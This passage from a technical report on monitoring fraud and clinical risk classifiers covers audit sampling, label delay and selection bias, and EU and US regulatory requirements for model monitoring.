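Deng studies how such audits compete with other work for analysts' time. The proposed system automates decisions in a score range only while random audits find few enough errors there, and analysts review everything else. On the public online-payment data, with labels arriving three days late, analysts reviewed 27.0% of all payments when 5% were audited. Auditing 10% reduced this share to 23.2%, because the better evidence allowed more automation. At 30%, the audits filled the analysts' time, and the share rose to 37.6%.

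Audited labels also get old. In one decision that Deng reproduces, 6,643 audited payments with an average age of 15 days contained 85 frauds. The statistical upper limit for the fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the permitted 2%, so the system approved 2,777 payments automatically that day. Later labels showed a fraud rate of 1.48% among those payments. The calculation assumed that the risk had stayed the same for those 15 days. If the bank had allowed for a rise of 0.007 percentage points a day, this score range would have failed the test.

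Deng proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, as Garg and colleagues did for accuracy. With an allowance of 0.05 points a day, the share of payments the system could approve automatically fell from 84.4% to 5.4%.

### Labels that the model has selected or altered

Random sampling matters because the labels that arrive on their own are often biased. For example, a bank may get labels only for the flagged payments its investigators check. In the fraud example with the newcomers, precision measured on these labels would stay at 75%, while the share of fraud caught fell from 60% to 37.5%.

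The bank can find the missing fraud by sampling payments the model let through. Before the newcomers arrived, 2,000 random unflagged payments would contain about four frauds, and afterwards about ten. An alarm set at eight or more frauds would go off about 5% of the time if nothing had changed and would detect the change about 78% of the time. Each sampled payment represents about 500 others, so ten frauds would mean about 5,000 missed frauds a month.

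Prati and de Faria propose a correction that takes less work. Until a case's label arrives, they count the case according to the model's calibrated probabilities. This helped recover the true recall in some of their real data sets but only partly corrected precision and F1. The correction depends on calibration, so it would count almost none of the frauds that evade the model by scoring close to zero.

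Alerts can also change the outcomes that a model predicts, which may have affected Kopanitsa's results in the section on clinical risk models. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra care, and the staff who respond prevent 30 of these cases. The labels then show 30 deteriorations. If 60 of every 100 flagged patients deteriorated in the months before the alerts went live, a monitor will show that precision has halved because the alerts worked. A model retrained on these labels may stop flagging such patients, who would then lose the care that prevented their deterioration.

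Withholding a random share of alerts would give clean labels, but few hospitals would accept that for sepsis. It is more practical to have doctors judge whether an alert was justified, using only the record up to the moment of the alert. The hospital can also limit its comparisons to months after the launch, as long as staff have responded to alerts the same way throughout.

### What the rules on monitoring require

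In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. It does not prescribe a statistical test. The act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so only one of this report's two main banking examples is covered. Under the 2024 text, most high-risk duties start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so providers should check which date now applies to their type of system.

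On 17 April 2026, American banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, a 2011 letter on model risk management, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, from the same month, still cites SR 11-7 as a mandate for ongoing validation. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, which would include the fraud and credit classifiers discussed here.

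The new guidance is not binding. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies behind it, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". An American bank can therefore largely decide for itself how thoroughly to test its monitors.
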